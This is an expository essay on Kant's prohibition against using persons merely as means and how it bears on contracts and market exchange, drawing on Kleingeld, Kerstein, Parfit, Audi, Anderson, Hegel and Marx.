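# Using people merely as means: Kant's prohibition and the ethics of contract and exchange

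## Kant's formula of humanity

The formula of humanity is a moral principle that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published in 1785. It forbids using a person merely as a means, as if he were only an instrument for someone's purposes. Pauline Kleingeld notes in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020) that people have invoked the prohibition in struggles against slavery, and that it informs the ethical codes for medical research on human subjects. It also raises a difficulty about ordinary commerce. A baker sells bread for money and his customer pays to get the bread, so each deals with the other to get something for himself. Most contracts are wrong if Kant forbade this, and if he did not, one has to explain how an honest sale differs from fraud. The answer depends a good deal on Kant's exact words and on the special sense he gave to several ordinary ones.

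Kant wrote the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a short book, to find and establish the supreme principle of morality. In it he states the formula of humanity: "So act that you use humanity", in yourself or in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (4:429). Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the Prussian Academy's German edition, and many translations print these numbers. Volume 4 contains the *Groundwork*, and volume 6 contains *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98), the later work in which Kant set out particular duties.

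Kant offers the formula as one version of the categorical imperative. An imperative is a command of reason to a will that might not obey it. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they tell a person what to do given some purpose of his, whether or not the purpose is good. Kant remarks at 4:415 that the instructions a physician follows to cure a man and those a poisoner follows to kill one are of equal worth as instructions. A person can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the purpose, but a categorical imperative binds him whatever his purposes are. Kant thinks there is only one categorical imperative, and he states it first as a test for maxims.

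A maxim is the general principle on which a person acts. According to Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person acting on a maxim wills to do a certain kind of act, in a certain kind of circumstance, for a certain end. Because a maxim includes the act's end, two merchants who charge the same honest price may be acting on different maxims. Under the first version of the categorical imperative, we must act only on maxims that we could at the same time will as universal laws. Kant holds that this version and the formula of humanity express the same law (4:436), but commentators disagree about whether he means that they have the same meaning or only that they yield the same duties.

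### Humanity, ends and prices

By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination, not the human species or kindness. He thinks this capacity distinguishes human beings from other animals. Because it can't be detached from the rest of a human being, Kant speaks interchangeably of using the humanity in a person and using the person. Kleingeld compares this to someone who runs a single program and correctly says that she is using her computer. Kleingeld also points out that Kant's verb is *brauchen*, "use", which two influential English translators turned into "treat". This change matters because one can treat a person badly without using them for anything.

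An end is ordinarily something that a person tries to bring about, such as a finished house or a profit. Humanity cannot be an end in that sense, since people already exist. Kant says at 4:437 that we must think of this end only negatively, as something we must never act against. Johnson and Cureton borrow an illustration from the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard. Few people spend their days trying to produce their own survival, but the aim of staying alive keeps them from picking fights with mobsters. Humanity, as an end in itself, similarly limits what a person may do to others while pursuing a house or a profit.

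Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, thinks it misleading to say, as philosophers often do, that humanity has supreme value. If humanity were a value, however great, it would make sense to sacrifice some of it to save more of it elsewhere. Bader cites Robert Nozick's remark that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of humanity simply as a means. Kant instead prohibits such use altogether, so a merchant may not cheat one customer even to stop a rival from cheating five. Bader therefore speaks of the status of humanity, which others must respect. This fits Kant's negative wording at 4:437 better than talk of a quantity to increase.

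Kant argues at 4:428–429 that persons have this standing. The things we want have worth only because we want them, so they cannot support a law that binds everyone. If there is a categorical imperative, something must exist whose worth does not depend on anybody's wants. Each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does the same, on the same rational ground, so Kant concludes that the principle holds objectively. Richard McCarty, in *The Formula of Humanity* (2014), finds the last step obscure. His objection has some force, because even if everybody thinks something about himself, it does not obviously follow that the thought is true of everybody. Kant calls the claim about other rational beings a postulate and promises grounds for it in the last part of the book, but McCarty thinks he did not provide them. We can still ask what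 the formula forbids without settling this, as Kleingeld does.

Kant introduces the vocabulary of trade at 4:434, where he writes that everything in the "kingdom of ends" has either a price or a dignity. This kingdom is an ideal union of rational beings under laws that they all give and all obey. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent, and a dignity if nothing can. Skill and diligence in work have a market price because they serve general human needs. Wit and humour have a "fancy price", which reflects taste rather than need. Humanity has dignity so far as it is capable of morality, and Kant places fidelity in promises alongside it, as having an "inner worth" (4:435).

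This list counts against the crudest version of the worry about commerce. Kant sees nothing wrong with a price for a joiner's skill, though the joiner himself and his good faith in keeping his word have no price. A page earlier, Kant says that the laws of the kingdom of ends concern how its members stand to one another "as ends and means", so people are useful to each other even in his ideal community.

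### The four examples

Kant applies the formula to four cases he already used for the universal-law version. A man in despair considers suicide. Another needs money and considers making a promise of repayment that he will not keep. A third has talents but would rather enjoy himself than develop them. The fourth is prosperous, sees others in great hardship, and decides that it does not concern him.

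Kant holds (4:429–430) that in the first two cases somebody uses a person merely as a means. The suicide uses himself to keep his condition tolerable until the end of his life, and the borrower uses the lender. The idler and the prosperous man do not use anyone this way. Kant allows that neglecting one's talents might be consistent with preserving humanity, but it does not further it. Mankind could likewise survive if nobody contributed to anyone else's happiness, provided nobody deliberately took anything away from it. But if others are ends in themselves, their ends must "as far as possible be also my ends", and the prosperous man refuses to adopt them.

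Not everyone observes this division. McCarty describes the idler, too, as using his own humanity merely as a means, and the Kant scholar Allen Wood claims that the words "merely as a means" add nothing to the content of the formula. Kleingeld's position is stronger. In all four cases the agent fails to promote humanity as an end, so Kant had no reason to sort them into two pairs unless the prohibition adds something of its own.

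The pairs correspond to perfect and imperfect duties. The translator of one English edition of Kant's *Groundwork* traces this distinction to the jurist Samuel Pufendorf and, before him, to Hugo Grotius. For Kant, a perfect duty allows no exception in favour of inclination (4:421). An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves him some choice about when and how much to do for it. Under the formula of humanity, perfect duties rest on the ban on using persons merely as means, and imperfect duties rest on the demand to further humanity as an end. For example, a shopkeeper must never lie to a customer to make a sale, but he may choose when to help people in need, as long as he sometimes does.

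### The lying promise

The second example concerns an agreement. *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised in 2023), traces much of the debate about using others merely as means to this one passage.

In Kant's example, a man who needs money knows he won't be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a fixed time. He plans to make the promise anyway. Under the universal-law version, his plan defeats itself, because if everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them or lend money on the strength of them. The formula of humanity concerns how he treats the lender. Kant writes that the borrower wants to use the lender merely as a means, without the lender also "containing in himself the end", because the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward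 him" and so cannot "himself contain the end of this action".

Kant says that the lender cannot agree to the borrower's *conduct* and cannot contain the *end* of the action, which is presumably that the borrower should have the money and never pay it back. To "contain" an end seems to mean having it as one's own. Later philosophers have built rival tests on these two phrases. Some ask whether the other person could share the end, and others ask whether he could consent or actually did. Kant does not say what sort of impossibility he has in mind. Kleingeld observes that the problem might be that the lender has not consented, that he could not rationally consent, or that the deception leaves him no chance to give or refuse consent.

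Kant adds that the conflict is easier to see in assaults on the freedom and property of others. The attacker ignores that his victims are rational beings, who must be "able to contain in themselves the end of the very ..." (4:430). A robber need not deceive anyone, so deceit alone cannot explain why making a lying promise uses someone merely as a means.

Some translators render Kant's verb *einstimmen* as "agree" and others as "consent". Samuel Kahn, in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, argues that it means something closer to "align" or "attune". He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and finds "consent" strained or nonsensical in sixteen. In one of these, Kant asks how things come to agree with our concepts of them, and things cannot consent. But Kahn allows that "consent" reads naturally in other passages, including one in which Kant asks whether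 an entire people could give its *Einstimmung* to a public law. A lender who hears a borrower's proposal is surely more like that people than like a thing under a concept. Kahn's list is a good reason not to conclude from the word alone that Kant meant consent, but a weaker reason to rule consent out.

In a footnote to the passage, Kant warns against confusing his principle with the old rule against treating others as you would not have them treat you. A criminal, he says, could use that rule to argue against the judge who punishes him. Kant plainly does not think the judge is in the wrong just because the criminal does not want his sentence. So when Kant writes that someone "cannot possibly agree" to how he is treated, he must mean more than that the person would rather not be treated that way.

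### How far the formula reaches

For Kant, using someone merely as a means always makes an act wrong, whatever good may come of it, but an act that avoids this can still be wrong. Kerstein points to Kant's discussion of contempt in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:462–464), on which a person can wrong another by showing contempt for him without using him for anything. The prosperous man of the fourth example also acts wrongly without using anyone. A seller who has not used his customer merely as a means may therefore still have failed to treat him as an end.

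The formula also covers how people treat themselves. Suicide is Kant's first example, and he later adds lying, lust and other violations of humanity in one's own person. Kerstein finds it hard to see how a liar uses *himself* merely as a means, and readers may well doubt some of the examples, but the principle does not depend on the doubtful ones. As Kahn notes, a servile person may consent to serve as a mere means to someone else's ends, and on Kant's view he ought not to. In an exchange, the formula therefore applies both to how each party uses the other and to how he allows the other to use him.

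Kant does not think that the state may enforce all of this. *The Metaphysics of Morals* has two parts, a doctrine of Right and a doctrine of virtue. Duties of Right, including contractual ones, concern people's outward freedom, and external laws can impose them. Duties of virtue belong to ethics and require a person to have certain ends. Kant holds in *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* that external legislation cannot impose these duties. A borrower who repays on time only because he fears the bailiff has fully met his duty of Right.

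## The argument that every exchange uses the other party merely as a means

Suppose a houseowner wants a garden wall. The least a mason would accept for building it is 2,400, and the most the owner would pay is 3,600. These limits are called their reservation prices. The two settle on 3,000, so each gains 600 relative to his reservation price. Neither lies or makes threats, the wall is sound, and the owner pays on time.

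It is hard to think of a more innocent bargain, yet the following argument condemns it along with every other:

1. Each party to an exchange deals with the other in order to get something he wants.
2. He would not deal with the other if he did not expect to get it.
3. So he values the other only as a means.
4. The formula of humanity forbids dealing with a person whom one values only as a means.
5. So every exchange is wrong.

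Steps 1 and 2 describe the deal over the wall accurately. The owner would have gone without a wall if the mason had insisted on 3,700, and the mason would have stayed at home if the owner had offered only 2,300. The argument moves from these facts about why the two men deal with each other to a claim about how each values the other, and then applies Kant's prohibition to reach a verdict. None of these steps depends on whether either man is honest. Kant's lying borrower also approaches the lender only to get money, so if the argument works, the mason violates the prohibition just as the borrower does. That is a good reason to suspect a mistake, but it does not show where the mistake is.

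### Which step to reject

One could deny that people trade only for what they can get. Badhwar (2008), in *Friendship and commercial societies*, points out that shopkeepers and their regular customers come to like one another, and that a purchase is sometimes little more than an occasion for a friendly visit. But she concedes that a good business relationship must be primarily instrumental. Partners who carried on after the partnership had begun to harm their business would be economically irrational. Her examples show that steps 1 and 2 are not true of every exchange, but they are true of a great many, and the argument would still be troubling if it showed only that those exchanges were wrong.

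Bruni and Sugden (2013), in *Reclaiming virtue ethics for Economics*, respond to the complaint that instrumental motives in markets corrode virtue. Calderón Gómez, Talisse and Weymark (2024), in *Market Virtues and Respect for Human Dignity*, summarise their view as holding that the purpose of a market is mutual benefit, and that a trader's virtues are the dispositions that help to bring it about. A mason who wants the owner to benefit from the wall does not value the owner only as a means, so step 3 is false of that mason. But many people buy bread without thinking about whether the baker benefits, and step 3 may still be true of them.

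The inference to step 3 is a better target. Steps 1 and 2 explain why the owner hired the mason and when he would have refused, but not what he would be willing to do to the mason to get his wall. Suppose the scaffolding turns out to be unsafe, and the owner stops the work for a week although he is in a hurry. He still hired the mason only to get a wall, and he still would not have paid 3,700, but he plainly cares about something besides the mason's usefulness.

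Badhwar makes the same point about buying a hot dog from a street vendor. The customer enters the relationship only as a means to her lunch, but the vendor is not a mere instrument, and how the two treat each other matters more than the hot dog. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2006), asked about two tennis players who dislike each other and meet only to play, says that treating someone as an end means giving that person's dignity and permissible ends "conduct-guiding importance". Another person's dignity and ends can guide what the owner does on the site even though they had nothing to do with why he wanted a wall.

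If the inference were sound, it would also condemn much outside commerce. Badhwar describes two members of a squash club, previously strangers, who play each other only for an invigorating game. Any other member of the same standard would have done as well, yet hardly anyone thinks that the players wrong each other. A theatre audience likewise comes for its own enjoyment and would be content with other actors of equal skill. She adds that these relationships would be instrumental even if the club and the play were free, so money is not what makes them instrumental.

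Still, some people do value others only as means. Kerstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee. He would treat her in whatever way suited him best, and he pays because that suits him. Parfit concludes that the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. Parfit therefore thinks the formula is mistaken if it forbids what step 4 says it forbids.

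A defender of Kant cannot escape the argument that way, because Kant holds that using a person merely as a means is always wrong. The defender can instead deny that such use consists in valuing someone only for his usefulness. The rival tests drawn from the lying promise are whether you could share my end (the end-sharing reading), whether you could consent (the possible-consent reading) and whether you actually do consent (the actual-consent reading). Although these readings agree on little else, step 4 as it stands is false on all three, because none of them makes the answer depend on how highly the owner thinks of the mason.

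### Anderson, Hegel and Marx on mutual use

Three well-known passages seem to support step 3. Each is worded too carefully to count as a rejection of exchange as such, although they are sometimes read that way.

Elizabeth Anderson writes in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993, p. 145) that traders regard their relation as "merely a means to the satisfaction of ends". Santori (2024) quotes this sentence in *The Market in the Kingdom of Ends* and takes it to echo Kant's formula, and so to mean that a trader egoistically uses the other party as a mere means. But Anderson's sentence is about the relation. An owner who hires a mason to build a wall can regard their relation as a mere means, and end it when the wall is finished, without regarding the mason as a mere means.

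Anderson does think poorly of the attitudes that markets involve. Badhwar lists the five features Anderson ascribes to market norms, which are "impersonal, egoistic, exclusive, want-regarding, and oriented to 'exit' rather than 'voice'". The hot-dog stand illustrates all five. The vendor and his customer need not know or care about each other's character, and each looks after his own interests. What each receives belongs to him alone. The vendor does not ask whether the customer ought to be eating hot dogs, and a customer who dislikes them goes elsewhere instead of arguing for a better recipe. Anderson calls the way of valuing suited to such goods "use" and ranks it below respect (p. 144).

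Readers disagree about how harsh this judgement is. Bruni and Sugden, whom Santori quotes, say that Anderson presents market norms as "a kind of second-rate morality". Santori himself thinks she comes close to calling the market immoral, though he allows that she may only mean that moral standards do not apply to it, as one might say of competitive sport. Neither reading reaches step 5. Badhwar reports that Anderson accepts that many things are "properly regarded as pure commodities", and she could hardly say so if she thought it wrong to buy and sell them. She worries that the market's way of valuing things will spread to goods such as friendship. The abstract of *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson 1990), which shares its title with a chapter of the book, accordingly refers to disagreement over the "proper extent of the market".

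The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel comes nearer to step 3 in his account of civil society, the sphere between the family and the state in which people pursue their private interests. In the addition to §182 of the *Philosophy of Right*, he writes that each member of civil society is his own end and "everything else is nothing to him". Since the member cannot get what he wants alone, other people are "means to the end of the particular member". Hegel is explicit here that persons are the means, but he adds that the member attains his end only "in the simultaneous attainment of the welfare of others". In §183 he describes a system in which each person's livelihood, happiness and rights are interwoven with everybody else's, and in the addition to §192 he writes that "we play into each other's hands and so hang together".

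Hegel calls the creation of civil society an achievement of the modern world, and he criticises Plato for excluding private interest from his ideal state. But he thinks that civil society, left to itself, displays "extravagance and want" that only the state can bring into harmony, and that anyone who pictures the state as a mere partnership is describing civil society instead. In §74 he says that the parties to a contract are related to each other as self-subsistent persons, so he cannot think that making a contract reduces either of them to a thing.

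Karl Marx's *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857–58, contains the fullest description of mutual use. In an exchange, Marx writes, "each makes use of the other, reciprocally, as his means". Both parties know that neither will get what he wants without serving the other. But this reciprocity is "irrelevant to each of the two subjects in exchange", except insofar as it satisfies his own interest. Both recognise that they have a common interest, but it does not motivate them. The mason knows that the owner will get a wall he badly wants, and knowing this may help him hold out for a better price, but he would lay the same bricks even if he did not care whether they pleased the owner.

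That is very close to steps 1 to 3. But Marx does not conclude that the mason and the owner wrong each other. He stresses that neither seizes the other's property by force and that each recognises the other as an owner and a person. To a shopkeeper, a worker with three shillings to spend is the equal of a king with three shillings. Marx calls exchange "the productive, real basis of all equality and freedom". He objects to people who use this picture to defend the whole of existing society. He thinks that "entirely different processes" go on beneath the surface, in which the equality and liberty disappear. For example, people must produce for exchange in order to live, and they did not choose that arrangement.

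Marx does not treat simple exchange as blameless either, since he says that it already contains, in latent form, the conflicts of the developed economy. But he attributes the trouble to a system of production, including wage labour, and does not deduce it from the fact that two traders use each other. He does speak of a "mere means" in the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, where he says that in eighteenth-century society the forms of social connection confront the individual as a mere means to his private purposes, but the means there, as in Anderson's sentence, are the ties between people.

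The view closest to step 5 is what Santori calls Moral Purism, which holds, supposedly following Kant, that markets are morally bad because self-interest drives them. Santori describes it as an implicit consensus among many writers on business ethics, not an established set of theories. Unlike the numbered argument, it rests on the idea that only a pure motive is good enough. Kant holds that an act done from self-interest has no moral worth, but he does not infer that it is wrong. In the *Groundwork* (4:397), he describes a merchant who charges every customer the same fair price because it is good for business. The merchant does what duty requires, though his act has no moral worth.

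### Kant's mason and his servant

Kant himself considered a case like the garden wall in lectures on natural right that he gave at Königsberg in 1784, while he was writing the *Groundwork*. His own text of the lectures does not survive, but a student's notes do. They bear the name of Gottfried Feyerabend and appear in English as Kant's *Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend* (2016). Bacin (2020), in *End in Itself, Freedom, and Autonomy*, points out that these are the only surviving student notes from Kant's courses on natural right, so scholars cannot compare versions as they do with his lectures on moral philosophy. He also finds the opening pages, which contain the relevant passage, somewhat confused. But those pages introduce the idea of an end in itself in terms close to those of the *Groundwork*. They are good evidence of what Kant was teaching, but weak support for an argument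 that depends on a single word.

According to the notes, a human being can serve another as a means, but a rational being is "never a mere means". Kant gives the example of a mason: "if the mason serves me as a means for building a house", then "I serve him back as a means to obtain money". Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, observes that Kant discusses the mason with *brauchen*, the same verb as in the formula, so Kant is not excusing the houseowner by denying that he uses the mason. A few lines later, Kant says that a servant under contract must also be an end and not a mere means, and explains, "He must also will it." He adds that the human will is limited by the condition that the wills of others consent.

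The notes give two answers without distinguishing them. The owner does not use the mason merely as a means because he serves the mason in return, whereas the master does not use the servant merely as a means because the servant has to agree. Reciprocity and consent are different reasons, since either can be present without the other. The difference is easy to overlook because an ordinary bargain involves both. In the garden wall contract, for example, each party gains 600 and each has agreed.

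Reciprocity alone is not enough to keep someone from being used merely as a means. Straight after the mason example in the notes, Kant mentions a goose in Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* that says man serves it too, since he gives it its food. The farmer feeds the goose and then eats it, so each serves the other. But Kant has just said that animals have no value in themselves, so getting something back cannot be what makes a being an end. A slave-owner who feeds and houses his slaves also gives them something in return, but he still uses them merely as means.

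The failure can occur even when neither side is helpless. Badhwar remarks that people who treat each other as mere instruments may be "mutual predators and victims". Suppose the owner and the mason each know a damaging secret about the other. The owner threatens to expose the mason unless he builds the wall, and the mason threatens to expose the owner unless he pays 3,000 for it. Neither waits to hear whether the other would have agreed anyway. The mason builds the wall, the owner pays him, and each man is 600 better off, as before. Each has served the other's purpose but has also wronged him.

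A return service is also not necessary. If a mason builds a wall for a friend as a present, he gets nothing for it, yet the friend who accepts does not thereby use him merely as a means. And if, as Marx observed, each party can know that he serves the other and be indifferent to it, reciprocity alone does not refute step 3. For step 3 to fail, a trader would have to care about the other's benefit, and Santori, like Sugden before him, develops the mason passage in that direction.

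Consent does better, because it explains what the blackmailing pair did wrong and shows what is missing from step 3. An honest owner will deal with the mason only if he gets a wall, and will take the mason's labour only if the mason agrees to give it. Steps 1 and 2 mention only the first condition. A shovel cannot consent or refuse, so an owner who accepts that the mason may refuse is not treating him like a shovel, however little he likes him. But the owner must accept this for the right reason. Kleingeld argues that someone who seeks consent only because willing people give less trouble still uses them merely as means.

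The consent answer also separates the mason from the lying borrower, which the numbered argument could not do. The mason agrees to build a wall for 3,000, and the owner gets that from him. The lender agrees to make a loan, but the borrower is not taking one, because he does not intend to repay. Kant's meaning is less clear when he says of the servant, "He must also will it". Kleingeld takes this to require the servant's actual consent to this work for this master. But the next sentence in the notes refers to the "universal consent of the will of others", which need not mean one particular servant's yes or no.

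## Using a person, and using a person merely as a means

A homeowner who hires a mason to build a garden wall uses the mason to get the wall. A neighbour whose vegetables grow better because the wall blocks the wind does not use him, although she benefits from his work without paying. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that benefiting from what someone has done does not by itself amount to using them. Kerstein illustrates this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes him on her usual route.

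A person can also serve your ends without your using him. Kleingeld imagines buying food for a sleeping friend who wants some. The friend gets what he wanted, but he hasn't used anybody, because he has done nothing. In another example, a woman at a dark music festival sits down on what she takes to be a large bag but is really a man in a drunken coma. Kleingeld thinks Kant would not say that she is using the man as a seat, though an onlooker might, because Kant judges the lying borrower by what the borrower "has in mind". On her definition, you use a person if, in the reasoning on which you act, he serves to promote your ends.

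A person can deliberately do something to another for a purpose without using him. Kerstein describes an usher at a concert who sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. She treats the spectator as an obstacle, and it would be odd to say that she uses him. T. M. Scanlon and Kerstein therefore require something more. On Kerstein's definition, an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with him to realise her end, and also intends his presence or participation to contribute to that end. The usher would have preferred an empty aisle. A baker who cuts his prices to draw customers from a rival harms the rival without using him, since the baker would do even better if the rival closed. But he does use his customers, because he cannot sell bread without them.

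This definition covers a great deal. Kerstein cites a case from G. A. Cohen in which someone uses another person to block the light from her eyes, just by positioning herself in the right place. The definition also implies that a doctor uses the patient whose life she is saving. Parfit finds that implausible, and Paulus Kaufmann holds that an agent does not use someone if she ultimately aims at a change in that person himself. The disagreement matters little for commerce, because a doctor who operates for a fee also wants the money, and so uses her patient on either view. A defense of exchange therefore cannot rest on denying that traders use each other.

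### "Use" and "treat"

H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, two leading Kant scholars of the mid-twentieth century, translated Kant's "use" as "treat". Kleingeld suspects that they did so because "using as an end" sounds awkward. Yet Kant repeats the phrase in later works, and says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that a human being must always "simultaneously be used as an end". Kleingeld takes him to mean that we must use people in a way consistent with their standing as ends in themselves.

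The choice between "treat" and "use" matters when a jogger collapses in a park, unconscious and not breathing, and a passer-by resuscitates her. She cannot consent, so if the formula forbids *treating* people in ways to which they have not consented, the passer-by has violated it, which is absurd. Kleingeld replies that the passer-by does not *use* the jogger, because his end is to save her life and his means is resuscitation. It would be different if he roamed the parks looking for people to revive so that he could become famous. But by Kerstein's definition the passer-by does use the jogger, just as the doctor uses her patient, and then the missing consent is a problem again. So a better translation is not enough, and Kleingeld must also defend a narrower notion of use, perhaps one like Kaufmann's.

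The word "treat" also covers wrongs that involve no use. Japa Pallikkathayil proposes that one treats a person merely as a means if one violates her rights or expresses a denial of her equal standing. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* point out, a criminal who shoves someone out of his way as he escapes treats her merely as a means, and so does someone who ridicules her. A shopkeeper who mocks a customer's accent wrongs him, but it is hard to see what the shopkeeper is using the customer for. *Blind Spots*, a draft paper on what it means not to treat someone as an end, argues that some wrongs do not amount to treating a person like a thing, because they relate to her specifically as a person. Mockery seems to be one of these wrongs, since one cannot mock a thing.

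*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022), a reply to Kleingeld, argues that keeping "use" throughout the formula creates a problem of its own. If the whole formula concerns use, then the demand to use humanity always as an end covers only the people we are using. A baker would owe nothing under it to a hungry man who never enters his shop. The paper therefore proposes that the ban on mere use should concern use and the positive demand should concern treatment. This fits Kant's fourth example, in which the prosperous man fails people he is not using, but not Kant's sentence, which has one verb for both demands. In an exchange the parties use each other, so the ban applies to them whichever verb one prefers.

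### "Merely" as a description of attitude

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, starts with how we ordinarily talk about using people. We use a companion as a ladder when we stand on his shoulders, and as a dictionary when we ask him how to spell a word. Neither is wrong, so people who complain "You were just using me" must be objecting to something else. Parfit explains the difference with two scientists who experiment on animals. One chooses whatever methods give the best data, regardless of the pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals as means, but only the first uses them merely as means. This is true even when one of the first scientist's experiments happens to be painless, because she would inflict any amount of pain if it were slightly more convenient.

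In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gives a rough definition, which Kerstein quotes. We use a person merely as a means if we use him while thinking of him only as an instrument, disregarding both his welfare and his moral claims, and would treat him in whatever way best served our purposes. On this definition, whether we use someone merely as a means depends partly on what we would have done if the facts had been different.

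Surprisingly little moral restraint is enough to avoid treating someone merely as a means. In the 1930s, bandits held up a boat carrying Parfit's mother along a Chinese river. Their principles permitted them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to lose her engagement ring or wedding ring. Parfit says that even if the bandits acted wrongly, they did not treat his mother merely as a means, because a moral belief limited what they would do to her.

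In *Means, Ends, and Persons* (2016), Robert Audi defines treating a person merely as a means in terms of motivation. Someone does this if he acts towards the person from instrumental motives, has no concern for any other aspect of what he is doing, and is disposed not to acquire such a concern. Paul Formosa, reviewing the book, gives the example of a man who stops a woman in the street to ask for directions and treats her like a map. After answering him, she starts to choke. He has used her *solely* as a means if he is disposed to help her, but *merely* as a means if he is not.

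In Audi's terms, a customer who wants only bread from the baker uses him solely as a means. She does not use him merely as a means unless she would take her loaf and leave if he collapsed behind the counter.

### The gangster's coffee

Parfit describes a gangster who treats a barista just as he would treat a vending machine. He would rob her if it were worth the trouble, as he would smash the machine, but for one cup of coffee it is easier to pay. On Parfit's definition, he uses her merely as a means.

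If using a person merely as a means is always wrong, it is hard to say what the gangster should have done instead of buying his coffee. Going without it would not have improved his attitude, and the barista would have lost a sale. The problem is worse with selfish promises. Parfit observes that someone who intends to *keep* a promise for self-interested reasons could be said to want to use another person merely as a means, just as Kant says of the lying promisor. If that made keeping the promise wrong, a selfish debtor would act wrongly whether or not he repaid the loan.

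Parfit considers revising the principle to say that it is always wrong to regard someone merely as a means, but wrong to treat her that way only if one also harms her without her consent. On this version, the gangster may buy his coffee because the barista isn't harmed. But suppose a malfunctioning machine threatens the life of the gangster's child, and he can save the child only by bruising a stranger's leg, causing her mild, brief pain. Parfit thinks this is justifiable, even if the gangster regards the stranger as a tool. He concludes that the principle should apply only to attitudes, and that we should judge a harmful act by whether the harm was necessary for some good aim and not too great in proportion to it.

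One could instead weaken the prohibition. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kerstein holds in *How to Treat Persons* (2013) that using someone merely as a means is wrong only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. This may help in emergencies. But if one keeps Parfit's definition, it does not help with the coffee example, since a man's wish for a hot drink is unlikely to outweigh a wrong.

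Scanlon also distinguishes a bad attitude from a wrongful act, and Kerstein cites him when discussing a salesman who wants his company's latest sales leads. The salesman tells the office manager that he will reveal she is a lesbian unless she gets them for him. Nearly everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She takes the threat for an ill-advised joke and agrees to get them. The gangster did nothing to the barista except pay her, but the salesman made a threat, so it is less convincing to say that he revealed a moral deficiency without doing anything wrong.

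Other philosophers keep Kant's prohibition but reject the definition. Kerstein imagines a lying borrower who has some scruples. He would not murder the lender's family for money, and he would not make the false promise if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. He therefore has some concern for the lender and does not see him as a tool to be used in any way whatever. By Parfit's and Audi's definitions, he does not seem to use the lender merely as a means, but by Kant's he does. The same is true of Parfit's bandits, since Kant lists assaults on property among the clearest violations of the formula and makes no exception for robbers who leave their victims half of what they have.

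*A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership* (Taylor, 2004) lists ways that someone looking for the easiest way to get another person's help might proceed. He might first look for a partner who shares his aim, and then for a volunteer. If that fails, he can hire the person honestly, hire him by fraud, threaten him, or use force. Someone who cares only about getting help as easily as possible may use an honest contract on Monday and fraud on Tuesday, with the same attitude on both days. His attitude therefore cannot explain why only Tuesday's contract was wrong. Parfit can explain it by the harm that the fraud does, but he then has to locate the wrong in something other than using people merely as means.

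The case of the scrupulous borrower is good evidence that Parfit and Audi are describing something other than what Kant prohibited. Formosa notes that Audi means to develop his view independently of Kant, so this is no objection to Audi. Rejecting the definition also does not by itself show that the gangster avoids using the barista merely as a means. Kleingeld, for example, requires people to make their use of others conditional on consent as a matter of principle, and a man who would rob the barista if he stood to gain does not do that.

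### The honest shopkeeper

Kant's merchant at 4:397 charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. He could instead have acted from duty or, though Kant thinks this unlikely, from a love for his customers that kept him from favouring one over another. The fixed price would conform with duty in each case, but Kant gives moral worth only to acts done *from* duty. Parfit relies on this distinction when he says that the gangster's payment has no moral worth but is not wrong.

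Kant can deny that an act has moral worth without criticizing it. At 4:398, he describes people who help others because they enjoy spreading happiness. He says their conduct lacks moral worth but deserves praise and encouragement. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:93), he writes that reason does not require us to give up our claims to happiness, only to disregard them when duty is in question. So the mason may want his 3,000 as much as he likes, provided he does not skimp on the mortar to increase his profit.

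The view that Santori calls Moral Purism confuses moral worth with permissibility. A purist finds self-interest behind an honest price and concludes that the trade is tainted. At most he has shown that the merchant deserves no moral credit for being honest, and usually he hasn't shown even that, because a merchant who profits from honesty may still be honest from duty. To begin to tell whether he is, we would have to see what he does when honesty costs him money. Kant warns at 4:407 that we can never entirely uncover the hidden motives even of our own acts.

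Still, motive and permissibility are harder to separate in Kant's ethics than Parfit's use of the distinction suggests. The categorical imperative tests maxims, and "charge an honest price" is a different maxim from "charge an honest price as long as it pays". At 4:397 Kant says only that the merchant's conduct conforms with duty, not whether the merchant's maxim would pass the test. Paying for a cup of coffee also conforms with duty.

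### Whether one may use humanity at all

All these accounts assume that the formula lets us use people as means in some ways and not in others. Tatiana Patrone (2018), in *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means*, denies that it lets us use *humanity* as a means at all. She argues that Kant's use of the verb *brauchen* in ethical contexts does not support the usual reading, and that his philosophy does not need a class of acts that use humanity while respecting it as an end. She also argues that without strict criteria for "merely", people can defend impermissible acts and policies by saying that these also respect humanity as an end. Her example is the debate over saviour siblings, children whom parents conceive partly so that they can donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. Patrone concludes that any act that uses humanity as a means treats it merely as a means, and is therefore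 unacceptable.

The argument from public debate is a reason to define "merely" more carefully. It is a weaker reason to adopt the strict reading, because that reading requires criteria for when an act uses humanity, and people could abuse vague criteria just as easily as a vague "merely".

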